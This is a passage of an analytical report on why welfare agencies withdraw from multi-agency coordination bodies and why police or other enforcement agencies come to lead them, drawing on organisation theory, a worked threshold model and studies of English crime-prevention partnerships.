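# Why social-service agencies leave multi-agency bodies and enforcement agencies come to lead them

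## What a coordination body is and how its membership and leadership can change

A coordination body is a standing group, task force, committee or panel through which several government agencies act on one problem while each keeps its own budget and chain of command. Governments have created them for youth crime, illegal drugs, domestic violence, cults, counter-insurgency and, more recently, the testing of artificial intelligence. Many include police or prosecutors alongside teachers, doctors and social workers. The hypothesis under test is that, over time, the social-service members of these mixed bodies tend to stop attending, or still attend but lose influence, and an enforcement, intelligence or military agency comes to lead them.

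The terms need to be defined before any test can start. *Policy Coordination and Integration*, a research agenda for the field, cites a literature review that found ten overlapping concepts in use for this kind of work. Everyday phrases such as "dropped out" or "took over" are also ambiguous, since each covers several different events.

### Why governments create them

Some problems span several departments. Peters (2018), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, gives the example of schools, where teaching fails if pupils are hungry or afraid of gangs on the way to class. Departments also cause problems when they act without consulting each other. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security decided that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico, but failed to tell the State Department, which then had to issue millions of them.

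Peters uses the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between negative coordination, in which agencies only avoid interfering with each other, and positive coordination, in which they look for solutions that benefit all of them and their clients. He also reproduces Les Metcalfe's nine-step scale, which rises from ministers deciding independently, through exchanging information and then consulting, to a single government strategy. An agency can drop several steps on a scale like this and still be listed as a member.

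Peters notes that health and law enforcement organisations see illegal drug use very differently. Coordination gets easier if they can agree on what sort of problem it is. If they can't, the agency that leads the body probably has a large say in which view it works from, which is the main reason its leadership matters.

### The main forms

A cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose collective decisions bind the whole government. In Britain the prime minister creates and abolishes these committees at will and picks their members, according to *Cabinet committees*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. In May 2026 there were ten committees and two sub-committees. The government had disbanded its Future of Work Committee in November 2025 and set up three new committees, including a Domestic and Border Security Committee. A department can lose its seat through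 such changes without choosing to leave.

An interministerial mission is a French office that works across ministries on one subject. It is usually founded by decree and attached to the prime minister. The Assemblée nationale's *Missions interministérielles statistiques*, a written reply of November 2019, lists thirteen missions, delegations and delegates of this type, five of which had already closed. The one on drugs dates from 1982.

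"Task force" is a looser term. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its guide *Managing for Results* (2012) groups task forces, working groups, councils and committees together, and distinguishes them by whether department heads or programme-level staff lead them. GAO uses "lead agency" to mean the one department accountable for an initiative. To make the role easier to observe in the cases, this report defines the lead agency as the member that chairs the body, sets its agenda or houses its staff. Two agencies can share the role. The US pandemic plan made the health department responsible for the medical response and Homeland Security responsible for borders and critical infrastructure. When the 2009 H1N1 influenza turned out to need mainly a medical response, the health department was responsible for most of the key activities.

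Local case panels discuss named people. The British example is the MARAC, or Multi-Agency Risk Assessment Conference, where police, health, child protection, housing, probation and victims' advocates share what they know about a victim at high risk of domestic abuse and agree who will do what. The domestic abuse charity SafeLives reports in its guide *What is a MARAC?* that there are 270 across the UK. Police forces often supply the chair, and no statute requires an area to have a panel. Under SafeLives' *MARAC action planning guidance for professionals in Scotland*, a representative of each of nine baseline agencies should attend consistently. This guidance differs from a duty to take part, which is a legal obligation on an agency to attend, share information or contribute.

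### Coercive, welfare and technical agencies

A coercive agency works mainly through force, arrest, prosecution, detention, deportation or secret surveillance. Examples are police, prosecutors, immigration enforcement, intelligence services and the military. A welfare agency works mainly through care, teaching, treatment, housing or income support. A civilian technical agency, such as a national standards institute, measures, researches or sets standards and has no coercive powers. In multi-agency bodies on AI, coercive agencies sit mostly with technical agencies and seldom with welfare agencies, so evidence from policing or drugs policy applies to them only by analogy.

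These definitions depend heavily on the words "main tools", and some agencies don't fit them well. A consumer regulator, for example, can compel companies by fining them, but it has no holding cells or informants and doesn't provide care. The least bad option is to leave it outside all three classes and not count its leadership of a body as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

A health agency that can detain patients is harder to classify. Bittner (1995), in *Capacity to Use Force as the Core of the Police Role*, distinguishes police force from the force that society allows certain professionals, such as mental hospital attendants, to use only against specifically named persons. By that reasoning, a psychiatric service is still a welfare agency because detention is a limited exception to its usual work, though detained patients may disagree.

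An intelligence service counts as coercive here even if it makes no arrests, because it watches people in secret and other agencies can act on what it finds. Someone who reserves the word for physical force would disagree, so any conclusion about a case that depends on this choice is weak. Because a large department like Homeland Security runs both immigration enforcement and disaster relief, we classify the office that chairs the body rather than its parent department.

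A better-known division of this kind, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's left and right hands of the state, draws the line in a different place. In the passage published in Variant, the left hand includes social workers, teachers and rank-and-file magistrates, while the right hand includes finance ministry technocrats, banks and ministers' private offices. The conflict he describes is over money, and neither list includes the police.

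### Four outcomes that people run together

A hypothetical town panel on youth violence has five members: the police, the prosecutor's office, the schools department, children's social services and a mental health service. The head of social services chairs it, her office keeps the files, and the panel meets monthly to review about twenty cases.

Exit means that a member formally leaves or stops sending people. The mental health service, for example, exits in March if it writes a letter of withdrawal that month or if it leaves its seat empty from then on without writing one.

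Nominal membership means that a member stays on the list but sends only junior staff, contributes no money or brings no cases. Suppose the schools department is still listed as one of the panel's five members but sends a trainee in place of its deputy director. The trainee takes notes, cannot promise anyone a school place and never raises a pupil's case.

A coordination body changes lead when the chair, the secretariat or the power to make the final decision passes from one agency to another. For example, the head of social services may retire and a police superintendent may succeed her as chair. These roles can also move separately. If social services kept the chair while a police officer drafted the agenda and held the files, a good deal of control would have passed to the police.

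Replacement is the easiest change to miss because the old body survives while its work or decisions move to a new body with a different lead. For example, the police might start a weekly "priority group" for the six most serious cases, while the old panel keeps its chair and all five members but discusses only the other fourteen. Someone who studied only the panel would see no change in its membership or leadership.

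The lead of MIVILUDES, France's mission against cults, changed in 2020, when a decree moved it from the prime minister's office to the Interior Ministry with all its tasks intact, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dérives sectaires la Miviludes intègre le ministère de l'Intérieur* reported. The decree that created MIVILUDES in November 2002 had abolished an earlier mission on the same subject, but the lead did not change then, because the new mission was still attached to the prime minister, according to Religion.info's *France nouvelle mission officielle sur les dérives sectaires* (2002). Many other bodies simply end, as the US President's Council on Food Safety did after less than three years, and such an ending is not evidence of drift.

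### What the records can show

| Outcome | Records that would show it | Where they mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Amendments to the founding decree; successive membership lists; attendance in the minutes | An empty seat produces no document, and lists appear late |
| Nominal membership | Rank of those attending; secondments; budget lines; cases each member refers | Low rank may be normal for every member |
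| Change of lead | Decree naming the chair or parent ministry; employer of the secretariat; signatures on decisions | The person who signs may not be the one who decides |
| Replacement | Founding document of the newer body; money and cases moving to it; who signs decisions | The older body's own papers look normal |

In a secondment, which GAO calls a personnel detail, a specialist does tasks for another agency while still employed by their home agency. A secondment is good evidence of the home agency's commitment because that agency gives up some of the specialist's time every month.

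Membership lists are the easiest record to find but the weakest evidence of who takes part. The British government's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership*, updated on 11 May 2026, gives chairs, members and terms of reference. For its first committee, it adds that other ministers will be invited depending on the agenda, so the list doesn't show who attends. Lists also lag behind events. The Institute for Government notes that the press reported new committees between November 2020 and October 2021, but no list was published in that period. In France, the membership may be set out in a different document from the founding decree. When a deputy asked why the civil service ministry had no seat on MIVILUDES's executive committee, the reply in the Assemblée nationale cited a separate order of 3 March 2003.

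Minutes get closer to what members do, but members may tailor what they say to the minutes. Duport, Durieux and colleagues (2007), in *Rapport sur la coordination du travail interministériel*, audited the French system of meetings between ministries, of which there were 1,635 in 2006. The official minutes, called *bleus*, reported the debates so literally that participants recited stock positions to prove to their own ministries that they had defended the ministry's position. A researcher who counts how often a welfare ministry objected in such minutes may be counting objections made for the record. The auditors recommended recording the arguments without naming the ministry behind each one, which might well have improved the meetings but would have made the minutes useless as evidence of which ministries had influence.

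The same audit found that ministries in general often sent people too junior to influence the discussion. GAO describes the same problem in the United States. The disaster agency's long-term recovery branch included the right agencies, but their officials didn't always have enough authority to settle the problems the group identified. In October 2006 an advisory committee on hydrogen energy asked for members at assistant secretary level or above on the government's working group, and the Energy Department responded with a new task force that included deputy assistant secretaries and programme directors. Because the problem isn't specific to social-service agencies, we can conclude little from the presence of a junior social worker on a panel without knowing how senior the police representative is.

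Signatures and titles also need caution, because a body can exist formally while decisions are made elsewhere or its top post is empty. David Hanson, a former British minister, told the Institute for Government that with cabinet committees "really the decisions were being made somewhere else". The 2019 French table shows that MIVILUDES still existed under its founding decree, although the post of head had been vacant since October 2018.

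### The two claims, and how to choose cases

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that welfare members leave, through exit or nominal membership, more than the coercive members of the same body do. The first part is comparative for the reason just given about junior staff. The second is that coercive agencies come to lead bodies they did not lead at the start, through either a change of lead or replacement. A MARAC that police have chaired since its first meeting has a coercive lead but does not fit the second part, because the police did not take the lead from another agency. The Interior Ministry, which is responsible for police, did take over MIVILUDES, but from the prime minister's office rather than from a welfare agency.

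Either claim can be true without the other. In the invented panel, the schools and the mental health service could leave while social services kept the chair, or the police could take the chair while every welfare member stayed. Something like the second case happened at Plum Island, a US government laboratory for animal diseases, although the parallel is limited because the laboratory is not a coordination body. Congress transferred it from the Agriculture Department to Homeland Security in 2003, and the Agriculture Department kept working there under an agreement between the two. Researchers have offered various explanations for why welfare agencies leave and why enforcement agencies come to lead, and an explanation that fits one change need not fit the other.

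To find out why welfare members leave these bodies and the police take over, researchers need to compare the bodies where this happened with those where it did not. Suppose 20 of 200 bodies drifted in this way, and 18 of those 20 had seen their welfare budgets cut. Someone who looked only at the 20 might blame the cuts. But if 162 of the other 180 bodies had the same cuts, then 18 of the 180 bodies with cuts drifted, as did 2 of the 20 without cuts, which is 10 per cent of each group. The cuts made no difference in this example, and studying only the 20 bodies could not have shown that, or that drift was rare.

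This happens to careful scholars as well. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, took three highly regarded studies in comparative politics and tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the outcome. Each time the conclusions changed. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that qualitative researchers have reason to worry about selection bias even if they do not aim to generalise their findings, though they think misunderstandings have stalled parts of the debate. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated different ways to select cases and found that they differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions.

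The cases come from several policy fields and countries, and include some that could count against the hypothesis. Canada's drug strategy is included because its lead moved from the health department to the justice department and back again. The Dutch and Nordic arrangements between police, schools and social services are possible counter-examples. The other cases are crime and domestic violence partnerships in England and Wales, programmes against violent extremism in Britain and the United States, French bodies on delinquency and cults, and American civilian agencies under military command. The sample is not random. Bodies that attract audits and parliamentary questions leave better records, and trouble is one reason for audits, so drift may well be more common in these cases than among coordination bodies generally. The cases can show whether the two outcomes occur together and whether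 they reverse, but not what share of all coordination bodies experience them.

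## Why members leave and why enforcement agencies take the lead: the proposed explanations

Most of the theories that might explain why social-service agencies leave a multi-agency body, or why an enforcement agency comes to lead it, come from research on other subjects. Organisation theorists were studying firms and their suppliers, an economist was studying dissatisfied customers, and international relations scholars were studying how states talk about threats. Some of the theories explain only why agencies leave, and others only why an enforcement agency takes the lead. They also differ on which happens first, so the order of events is often the best evidence for distinguishing between them.

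### Dependence on the member with the resources

The simplest explanation is that the police have more money, staff and data than the other members. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out resource dependence, the standard theory of how such inequalities turn into control. Its two case studies were about Israeli managers and American defence contractors, which are rather different settings from a committee of government agencies.

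The theory builds on Richard Emerson's 1962 definition of power, in which actor B has power over actor A to the extent that A depends on B. A's dependence rises with how much A wants something that B controls, and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, give Pfeffer and Salancik's version for organisations, which has three conditions: the resource must be important to the organisation, the other party must have discretion over who gets it, and there must be few alternatives. An electricity company doesn't meet the second condition because it can't simply refuse to sell electricity to one organisation, even though every organisation needs it.

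A large budget alone doesn't satisfy these conditions. Pfeffer and Salancik call a resource critical if the organisation could not continue functioning without it, and Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out that such a resource may be a very small part of total costs. In the invented youth violence panel, the police might employ fifty times as many people as the mental health service. But if the panel's plans keep failing for lack of treatment places, the mental health service controls the critical resource. Size probably still helps the police somewhat. Scott and Davis quote Pfeffer and Salancik's view that large organisations have more leverage over their environments.

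Pfeffer and Salancik argue that the sub-units best able to cope with an organisation's critical problems gain power in it, then use that power to influence who gets the top jobs. These sub-units tend to prefer people with backgrounds like their own. Nienhüser explains that powerful sub-units also try to direct attention to the parts of the environment where they can be useful. On this account, a police force with the only good data on youth violence would become indispensable, then turn the agenda towards what arrest records cover, and finally supply the chair. The last step is the least certain, because Pfeffer and Salancik had departments of a single organisation in mind, and the members of a coordination body have no common employer.

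The theory explains departures less well. Emerson listed four ways a weaker party can reduce an imbalance: withdraw, in the sense of caring less about what the stronger party controls; find another supplier; make the stronger party need it more; or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. The theory therefore fits welfare agencies forming a bloc as well as it fits them leaving. Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed overall, but finds that Pfeffer and Salancik never derived the conditions under which organisations comply or resist, which is a serious gap for our purposes.

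If unequal resources drive the change, the agency that controls money or information the other members cannot replace should come to lead. A police takeover of a body whose grant and case files were both held by the health department would be evidence against this explanation. So would a body that a social worker chaired for ten years while the police controlled every critical resource. Researchers also have to check that dependence is mostly one-way. According to *Resource Dependence Theory: A Meta-Analysis*, it is often reciprocal. Police, for example, need somewhere to send a fifteen-year-old they would rather not charge.

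In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry and colleagues (2013) address a concern they attribute to Pfeffer's own 2003 introduction, that resource dependence theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". This is a real risk in research on multi-agency bodies, because once you know that the police ended up in charge, you can nearly always find a resource they controlled and call it critical. A fair test would require researchers to identify the critical resource before looking at which agency leads.

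### What a lead organisation does to the other members

Provan and Kenis (2008), in *Modes of Network Governance*, study groups of three or more autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal. Such a group can govern itself jointly, let one member act as lead organisation, or set up a separate administrative body that provides no services of its own. They expect the lead organisation to vary by field. It is likely to be the police department in community policing, a hospital or clinic in community health, and the health department in local health policy. If they are right, police leadership of a crime panel can be explained without a special theory of coercive agencies, but police leadership of a body on school attendance would be much harder to explain.

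Provan and Kenis attribute the shift towards a single lead to fatigue. Members of a jointly governed network begin with enthusiasm, but the meetings take up more and more of their time, until a few members do most of the work and control gradually centralises. A lead organisation relieves the others of that burden, but they may become less committed and the network may come to serve the leader's needs. Provan and Kenis add that members are likely to drop out or greatly reduce their contributions if the network stays inefficient for long or if they doubt its legitimacy. On this account, members' effort declines both before and after one organisation takes the lead.

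Provan and Kenis also specify when each form should work. Joint governance suits fewer than about six to eight organisations that trust one another and agree on goals. A lead organisation suits a moderate number of organisations with little trust between them and moderately low agreement on goals. Police and social workers often disagree about what a youth panel is for, so bodies that include both are good candidates for a lead organisation. However, Provan and Kenis doubt that having a lead organisation is good for a network's long-term survival when members are only partly committed to the network's goals.

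Their last proposition is that a network with a lead organisation is unlikely to return to joint governance, because the leadership role becomes institutionalised and the conditions that favoured it are hard to undo. The network is more likely to move to a separate administrative body. Evidence against their theory would include a mixed body that went back to governing itself jointly, or welfare members who contributed just as much after the police took over. Their scheme does not cover a chair that passes from health to police, because the network has a lead organisation both before and after. It therefore explains why a body acquires a leader better than it explains why the leader changes. They present these ideas as theory and acknowledge that there was no empirical research on how the tensions they describe play out. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a systematic review of empirical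 papers that cite them, concludes that researchers have adopted their vocabulary, but this does not confirm their predictions.

Kerr (2007), in *Working in a multidisciplinary team*, describes the effect of a lead organisation. She was a social worker seconded to one of New Zealand's seven Family Safety Teams, which police led and which included police investigators and advocates for adults and children. She writes that her team worked on the police model. The police held briefings where social workers would have held team meetings, passed information down on a need-to-know basis, and gave rank the weight that social workers give to experience and insight. She attributes this to supervisors running a team in the way they know, not to ill will, and she expects that a social services supervisor would have run it very differently. She proposes an independent manager, which is close to Provan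 and Kenis's separate administrative body.

Kerr also describes how membership can become nominal without any conflict. A seconded worker can end up without proper support from either the home agency or the new team, and the home agency may find it easy to stop feeling responsible. This is one practitioner's account, and police had led these teams from the outset, so it is evidence about the effects of a police lead but not about its causes.

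### Mission, turf and the choice between leaving and complaining

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), a political scientist's account of why public agencies behave as they do, suggests an explanation that applies to both police and social workers. As The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarises it, Wilson divides officials into three levels. Operators do the front-line work and define the agency's culture by how they do it, managers act as a buffer between the front line and politics, and executives protect the organisation's turf and autonomy. Wilson thinks executives have good reason to be wary of joint ventures and of tasks far from the agency's central mission, and sending a deputy director to a monthly meeting about stabbings involves a school system in both.

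Wilson's argument applies to every agency, so it doesn't predict that welfare members will leave more often than coercive ones. One of his examples is J. Edgar Hoover, who for years kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because he thought it would damage the bureau. Police chiefs who reasoned like Hoover would decline to lead a body on truancy and stop attending a health department's addiction committee. If police leave welfare-led bodies as readily as social workers leave police-led ones, Wilson is right and the first part of the hypothesis, which compares the two groups, is wrong.

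Eugene Bardach, a public policy scholar, is more optimistic about turf. In *Getting Agencies to Work Together* (1998), he treats it as one of several obstacles that skilled managers can work around. In his view, two bodies with the same members and budgets could have quite different attendance because one had a better coordinator. This is plausible but hard to test from official records, which seldom show how good a coordinator was.

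Welfare agencies may also leave because they think the meetings don't help their clients, and they may be right. *Social work practice and identity in joined-up teams* (Frost and Robinson, 2004) reports an American study by Glisson and Hemmelgarn that followed services to 250 children from 32 public offices in Tennessee over three years. More coordination between organisations went with worse service quality and made no difference to how the children fared. The main predictor of good results was the atmosphere inside each office, including low conflict and clear roles. Attendance records would look the same whether an agency withdrew because it doubted that the meetings helped clients or because it was defending its turf, so a researcher would need the agency's internal memos to tell which.

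In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and try to change it, which he calls voice. When leaving is easy, fewer people complain, and those who leave first may be those who cared most about quality and would have complained most effectively. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. A credible threat to leave also makes a complaint more persuasive, so others may find it easier to ignore objections from a member that can never leave.

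Some of the British programmes impose a legal duty to take part, which makes it harder to leave a coordination body. If Hirschman's scheme is right, the minutes should then record more objections from welfare members, or those members should comply only on paper by sending a junior official with no authority. If a government imposed a duty and neither happened, the scheme would have failed that test. His argument about who leaves first also suggests that interviews with the remaining members may understate dissatisfaction, since the most dissatisfied members may have gone.

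### Confidentiality and clients' trust

Psychiatrists and drug counsellors depend on what clients choose to tell them. If clients believe that the police will hear it, they may reveal less or stop coming, and then the agency can't do its job. Frost and Robinson's definition of professionalism includes respect for client confidentiality, so some welfare members may see joint work with the police as a breach of professional ethics as well as a practical risk. Frost and Robinson also report a criticism by Allen that joined-up services let one agency's penalties extend to what another agency provides. For example, a person who fails to meet the employment service's work requirement could lose a right to housing. Clients who see this happen have a good reason to withhold information.

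If this is the main reason for leaving, the members that depend on voluntary clients should leave first. A youth counselling service can lose clients more easily than a schools department, whose pupils must attend. Departures should also cluster around new rules on sharing names, and some members should attend policy meetings but refuse to bring cases. We would have to doubt the explanation if housing and education agencies left first, or if members left a body that handled only anonymous statistics.

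Frost and Robinson observed five multi-agency children's teams in Britain, interviewed the members, and held focus groups on dilemmas taken from their work. In a health team, the social worker was the member whose coercive powers frightened people. Some doctors were reluctant to refer families to her because they thought social workers took children away, and feared that a referral would destroy their own relationship with the family. She also felt that some consultants blocked referrals because they saw no value in her work. No police were involved in this dispute, so low professional status can marginalise a welfare member even when no coercive agency plays a part.

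Their youth crime team did include police, and its members disagreed openly. They were divided over a proposed Christmas trip to Disneyland Paris for young offenders, which the police officer said only the social workers supported. They also argued about when to return a young person to court for breaking the conditions of an order. Yet the members stayed, and a youth support worker thought that the views of social workers and probation officers had grown closer over time as they checked one another's reports. This is the best evidence here against the idea that different professional values drive people out, but it is limited because the researchers interviewed current members and would have missed anyone who had resigned over the trip.

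### Crises and the decisions of governments

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), argue that an issue becomes a security issue through the way people present it. Someone in authority declares that it threatens the survival of something valued, such as the state or the nation, and claims that this justifies emergency measures outside normal political procedure. This declaration, which they call a securitising move, succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. A problem can therefore become a security issue without getting worse, or remain an ordinary policy issue even after a terrible event.

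Suppose a stabbing leads ministers to describe youth violence as a danger to the nation. Police and intelligence officers then look like the natural leaders, and the social worker's concern with family breakdown seems beside the point. Securitisation theory fits cases where the lead changed soon after a shock and ministers began using the language of threat before the change. It fits badly if there was no recent shock, or if officials adopted that language only afterwards to justify the transfer. Most of the changes considered here also moved a committee from one ministry to another by ordinary decree, which isn't an emergency measure. Calling them all securitisation loosens the definition so much that it explains very little.

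An elected government may also change the lead because it wants a different policy. It may have promised to be tougher on drugs, or the new interior minister may be more powerful than the health minister. This can happen without a crisis and without the welfare members losing interest. If this explanation is right, the change should come soon after an election or a reshuffle, it may affect several bodies at once, and a later government with other views should be able to reverse it. The prediction that it can be reversed conflicts with the inertia that Provan and Kenis expect, but their proposition is about the form of governance, and a minister can change the leader while keeping the form.

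If the police had taken over the agenda, the files and the staff years before the minister signed anything, that would count against political choice as the explanation, because the government would only have recorded a change that had already happened. If attendance was healthy until the decree and fell after it, the government's decision probably came first. The explanations can also combine, since a crisis gives a government both a reason and an opportunity to do what it already wanted. When an attack and an election fall within a few months of each other, I don't think the official record can usually separate the explanations.

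### Competence and the night shift

Many people in these bodies would give a more favourable explanation, that the police lead because they are good at it or because no other agency answers calls in the middle of the night. The police keep case records, run large operations and can enter a house. Kerr, who disliked the police style of management, describes a case that depended on police powers. An abusive man watched his partner so closely that she couldn't leave. A team member reached her secretly at court, the police arranged to arrest the man for a breach of bail, and the team used the time to move her and the children to a secret location.

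Competence and resource dependence are hard to tell apart, because Pfeffer and Salancik also expect power to go to whoever can cope with the critical problem. But under resource dependence, a powerful unit will try to keep its position after conditions change, while a lead based on competence alone should pass to someone else when the problem changes. Competence would predict the American health department's large role in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Resource dependence would better explain a police force keeping the chair of a drugs panel after the panel's work had moved almost entirely to treatment.

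The availability explanation is narrower. It can explain why police lead a team that responds to violence at night, but not why they would take over a planning committee with scheduled monthly meetings. If availability were enough, emergency departments, which are also open all night, would lead some of these bodies, and police leadership would be less common in towns with a 24-hour mental health crisis team.

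Neither version explains why welfare members would leave. A competent leader should, if anything, make the meetings more worthwhile. Evidence that attendance rose after police took the chair would support the competence explanation, because none of the other explanations here predicts such a rise.

The table sets out which of the four outcomes each explanation can account for, and when the change should come.

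| Explanation | Outcomes it can account for | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Change of lead; possibly exit | After one member gains control of money or data that others can't replace |
| Lead-organisation networks | Nominal membership; exit | Some effort lost before one member takes over, more afterwards |
| Mission and turf | Exit; nominal membership | When the body asks for work outside a member's mission |
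| Exit and voice | Exit, or nominal membership where leaving is costly | Few complaints before departure if leaving is cheap |
| Confidentiality and trust | Exit; refusal to bring cases | After new rules on sharing names |
| Crisis | Change of lead; replacement | After a shock and a change in public language |
| Government's choice | Change of lead; replacement | After an election or reshuffle, perhaps in several bodies at once |
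| Competence or availability | Change of lead | When the work comes to need police skills or night cover |

### A worked model of departures

Most of these explanations treat each member's decision separately. But a social worker may stay on a panel because the psychiatrist is there, and leave when the psychiatrist does. The model below is this report's own illustration and uses only invented numbers, so it can show how such a process would work but not that it happens.

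Five agencies sit on a panel, and each has a weight that stands for its influence over the agenda. The police have 50, prosecution 20, social services 15, health 10 and education 5. Every welfare member present receives the same gain from attending, which is 100 times the welfare members' share of the weights present:

$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{welfare weights present}}{\text{all weights present}}$$

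Education loses 32 points by attending, health 28 and social services 20. A member leaves if it loses more than it gains. The police and prosecution always stay.

| Welfare members present | Gain | Who leaves next | Police share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social services, health, education | 30 ÷ 100 gives 30 | Education (cost 32) | 50% |
| Social services, health | 25 ÷ 95 gives 26.3 | Health (cost 28) | 52.6% |
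| Social services | 15 ÷ 85 gives 17.6 | Social services (cost 20) | 58.8% |
| None | – | – | 71.4% |

Health and social services were both content at the start, when their gains exceeded their costs by 2 and 10 points, but they left because others had left. The police did nothing, yet their share of the influence rose from 50 to 71 per cent. So the departures in the first part of the hypothesis could help cause the dominance in the second. Kerr's account has the opposite order, with the police taking the lead first and the social workers becoming frustrated afterwards.

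Now suppose the law imposes a duty to take part, and an agency loses 3 points by staying away. Education would lose only 2 points by attending, so it attends. The gain stays at 30 and health and social services have no reason to leave, so the duty keeps all three members by changing only education's decision.

The timing of a duty can also matter, because a weak duty can preserve a full panel but fail to rebuild an empty one. With a penalty of 2.2 points, all three members would stay if the duty applied from the start. If it applied only after all three had left, social services would gain 17.6 points by returning alone but lose 20, and that net loss of 2.4 points is worse than the penalty. Neither of the others would return alone either. A penalty of 3 points would bring the members back one at a time, if each took into account the effect of its own return.

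The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the general theory of this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, but he also mentions people at a boring lecture who can't leave until enough others have gone. He credits the idea to Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, in which the threshold is for leaving a neighbourhood. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* reports that Schelling applied similar models to attendance at faculty seminars and found that the same group could settle at more than one stable level. The 2.2-point penalty also produces two stable levels, a full panel and an empty one.

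In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually everyone riots. Replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, and the riot stops at one person. If $F(x)$ is the proportion of people whose threshold is at most $x$, and $r(t)$ is the proportion who have joined by time $t$, then

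$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the process stops when this no longer changes $r$. The invented panel is a tiny version with thresholds for leaving of 0 for education, 1 for health and 2 for social services. Cut education's cost from 32 to 29, perhaps by holding the meetings at a school, and nobody has a threshold of 0 any more. All three stay without any legal duty.

Unlike the people in Granovetter's simplest case, the panel's members don't count equally. The gain would fall from 30 to 17.6 if social services left first, but only to 26.3 if education did. Granovetter allows for something similar by giving friends more influence than strangers. In one of his examples, 48 of 100 people have joined a riot, too few for someone with a threshold of 50 per cent. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and each friend counts double, the proportion becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5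 per cent, and the person joins.

Granovetter mainly warns against inferring people's attitudes from what the group ends up doing. Three empty welfare seats might suggest that the whole sector rejected the police, even though two of the three members had been satisfied. Chance also affects the outcome. He calculates that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly, just over half would produce no rioter or only one, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds. By analogy, two towns with the same laws and budgets could have very different panels because one happened to have a reluctant head of education. A researcher should find out who left first before looking for deeper differences between the towns.

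The whole result depends on the assumption that welfare members value one another's presence. If attending were worth a fixed 30 points whoever came, education would leave and the other two would stay. If each member cared only about its own share of the weights, all three would find the panel not worth attending from the beginning, and each departure would make it slightly more attractive to those who remained. The result also depends on how unequal the weights are. If the police weight were 43 instead of 50, the initial gain would be 32.3 and nobody would leave.

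In the model, the police only reduce welfare agencies' influence, although Kerr's rescue shows that they can be the reason a meeting is worth attending. The model also leaves out voice, since a member can only stay or go, and it assumes that each agency adds up advantages and disadvantages on a single scale. According to davekasten's LessWrong review of *Bureaucracy*, Wilson explicitly rejected the assumption that government agencies consistently maximise some shared, comparable measure of utility. A real schools department may stop attending because its one enthusiastic official changed jobs, without anyone there having made such a calculation.

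## Crime and domestic violence partnerships in England and Wales

Researchers have observed meetings between police, housing officers and social workers in England and Wales since the mid-1980s, long enough to check both parts of the hypothesis. The early evidence casts doubt on the second part, that enforcement agencies take over the lead, because the police helped to found most of the first crime prevention bodies and were among their strongest members from the start.

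### Housing estates in the 1980s

In 1984 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, and other departments issued a circular telling local agencies that the police could not prevent crime alone. The criminologist Geoffrey Pearson and four colleagues began studying the results in November 1985, in a northern English town and three parts of inner London. One of the team's papers, *Crime, Localities and the Multi-Agency Approach* (Sampson, Stubbs and colleagues, 1988), rejects both the "conspiratorial" view that the police use multi-agency bodies to recruit other agencies for police purposes and the "benevolent" view that all participants already agree on the aims.

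The team found that power was unequal. The police and housing agencies were the most likely to set the agenda and dominate discussion, and they sometimes made decisions outside the meetings. Other welfare agencies depended on these two and had less freedom to make their own decisions.

*Multi-Agency Approaches To Domestic Violence In A County In Northern England* (Welsh, 2003) recounts the team's example of a London neighbourhood where the police greatly increased their presence without warning the other agencies. Social services were unprepared for the children who came into care when officers arrested their parents. Social workers also kept information about clients from the police, but this affected the police much less than police secrecy affected social workers. In this case, police power came from making decisions that created work for social services, not from money or data that the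 police could withhold. Social services could do little that created comparable work for the police.

On another estate, women's groups thought the agencies responded badly to domestic violence. The police and the housing department had agreed that the estate's problem was crime made worse by poor design, and the women's complaint got little attention. This example only partly fits the hypothesis, since housing counts as a welfare agency under the definitions used here. The division was between agencies that had some control over the estate and groups that had none. Welsh points out, though, that most of the team's examples concern police power and few concern housing. She also suggests that the police may sometimes have acted alone because they didn't think about their partners, rather than because they wanted to dominate them.

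Housing officers in the northern town, who worked beside the police on one estate, did not feel powerful. They complained that information went to the police but none came back, and they feared that residents would stop trusting them if they passed on suspicions about vandalism or child abuse. The police dismissed the council's plan for residents' committees as "Playschool policing".

Such open quarrels may have been unusual. Crawford and Jones (1995), in *Inter-agency co-operation and community-based crime prevention*, criticise the Pearson team sympathetically, drawing on their own two-year study of projects in cities and shire counties. Welsh reports that Crawford and Jones found members mostly avoided conflict. Crawford later described two ways they did this. Members moved difficult matters to informal settings, where less powerful members might not be invited, or they adopted so many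 aims that every agency could find one it liked.

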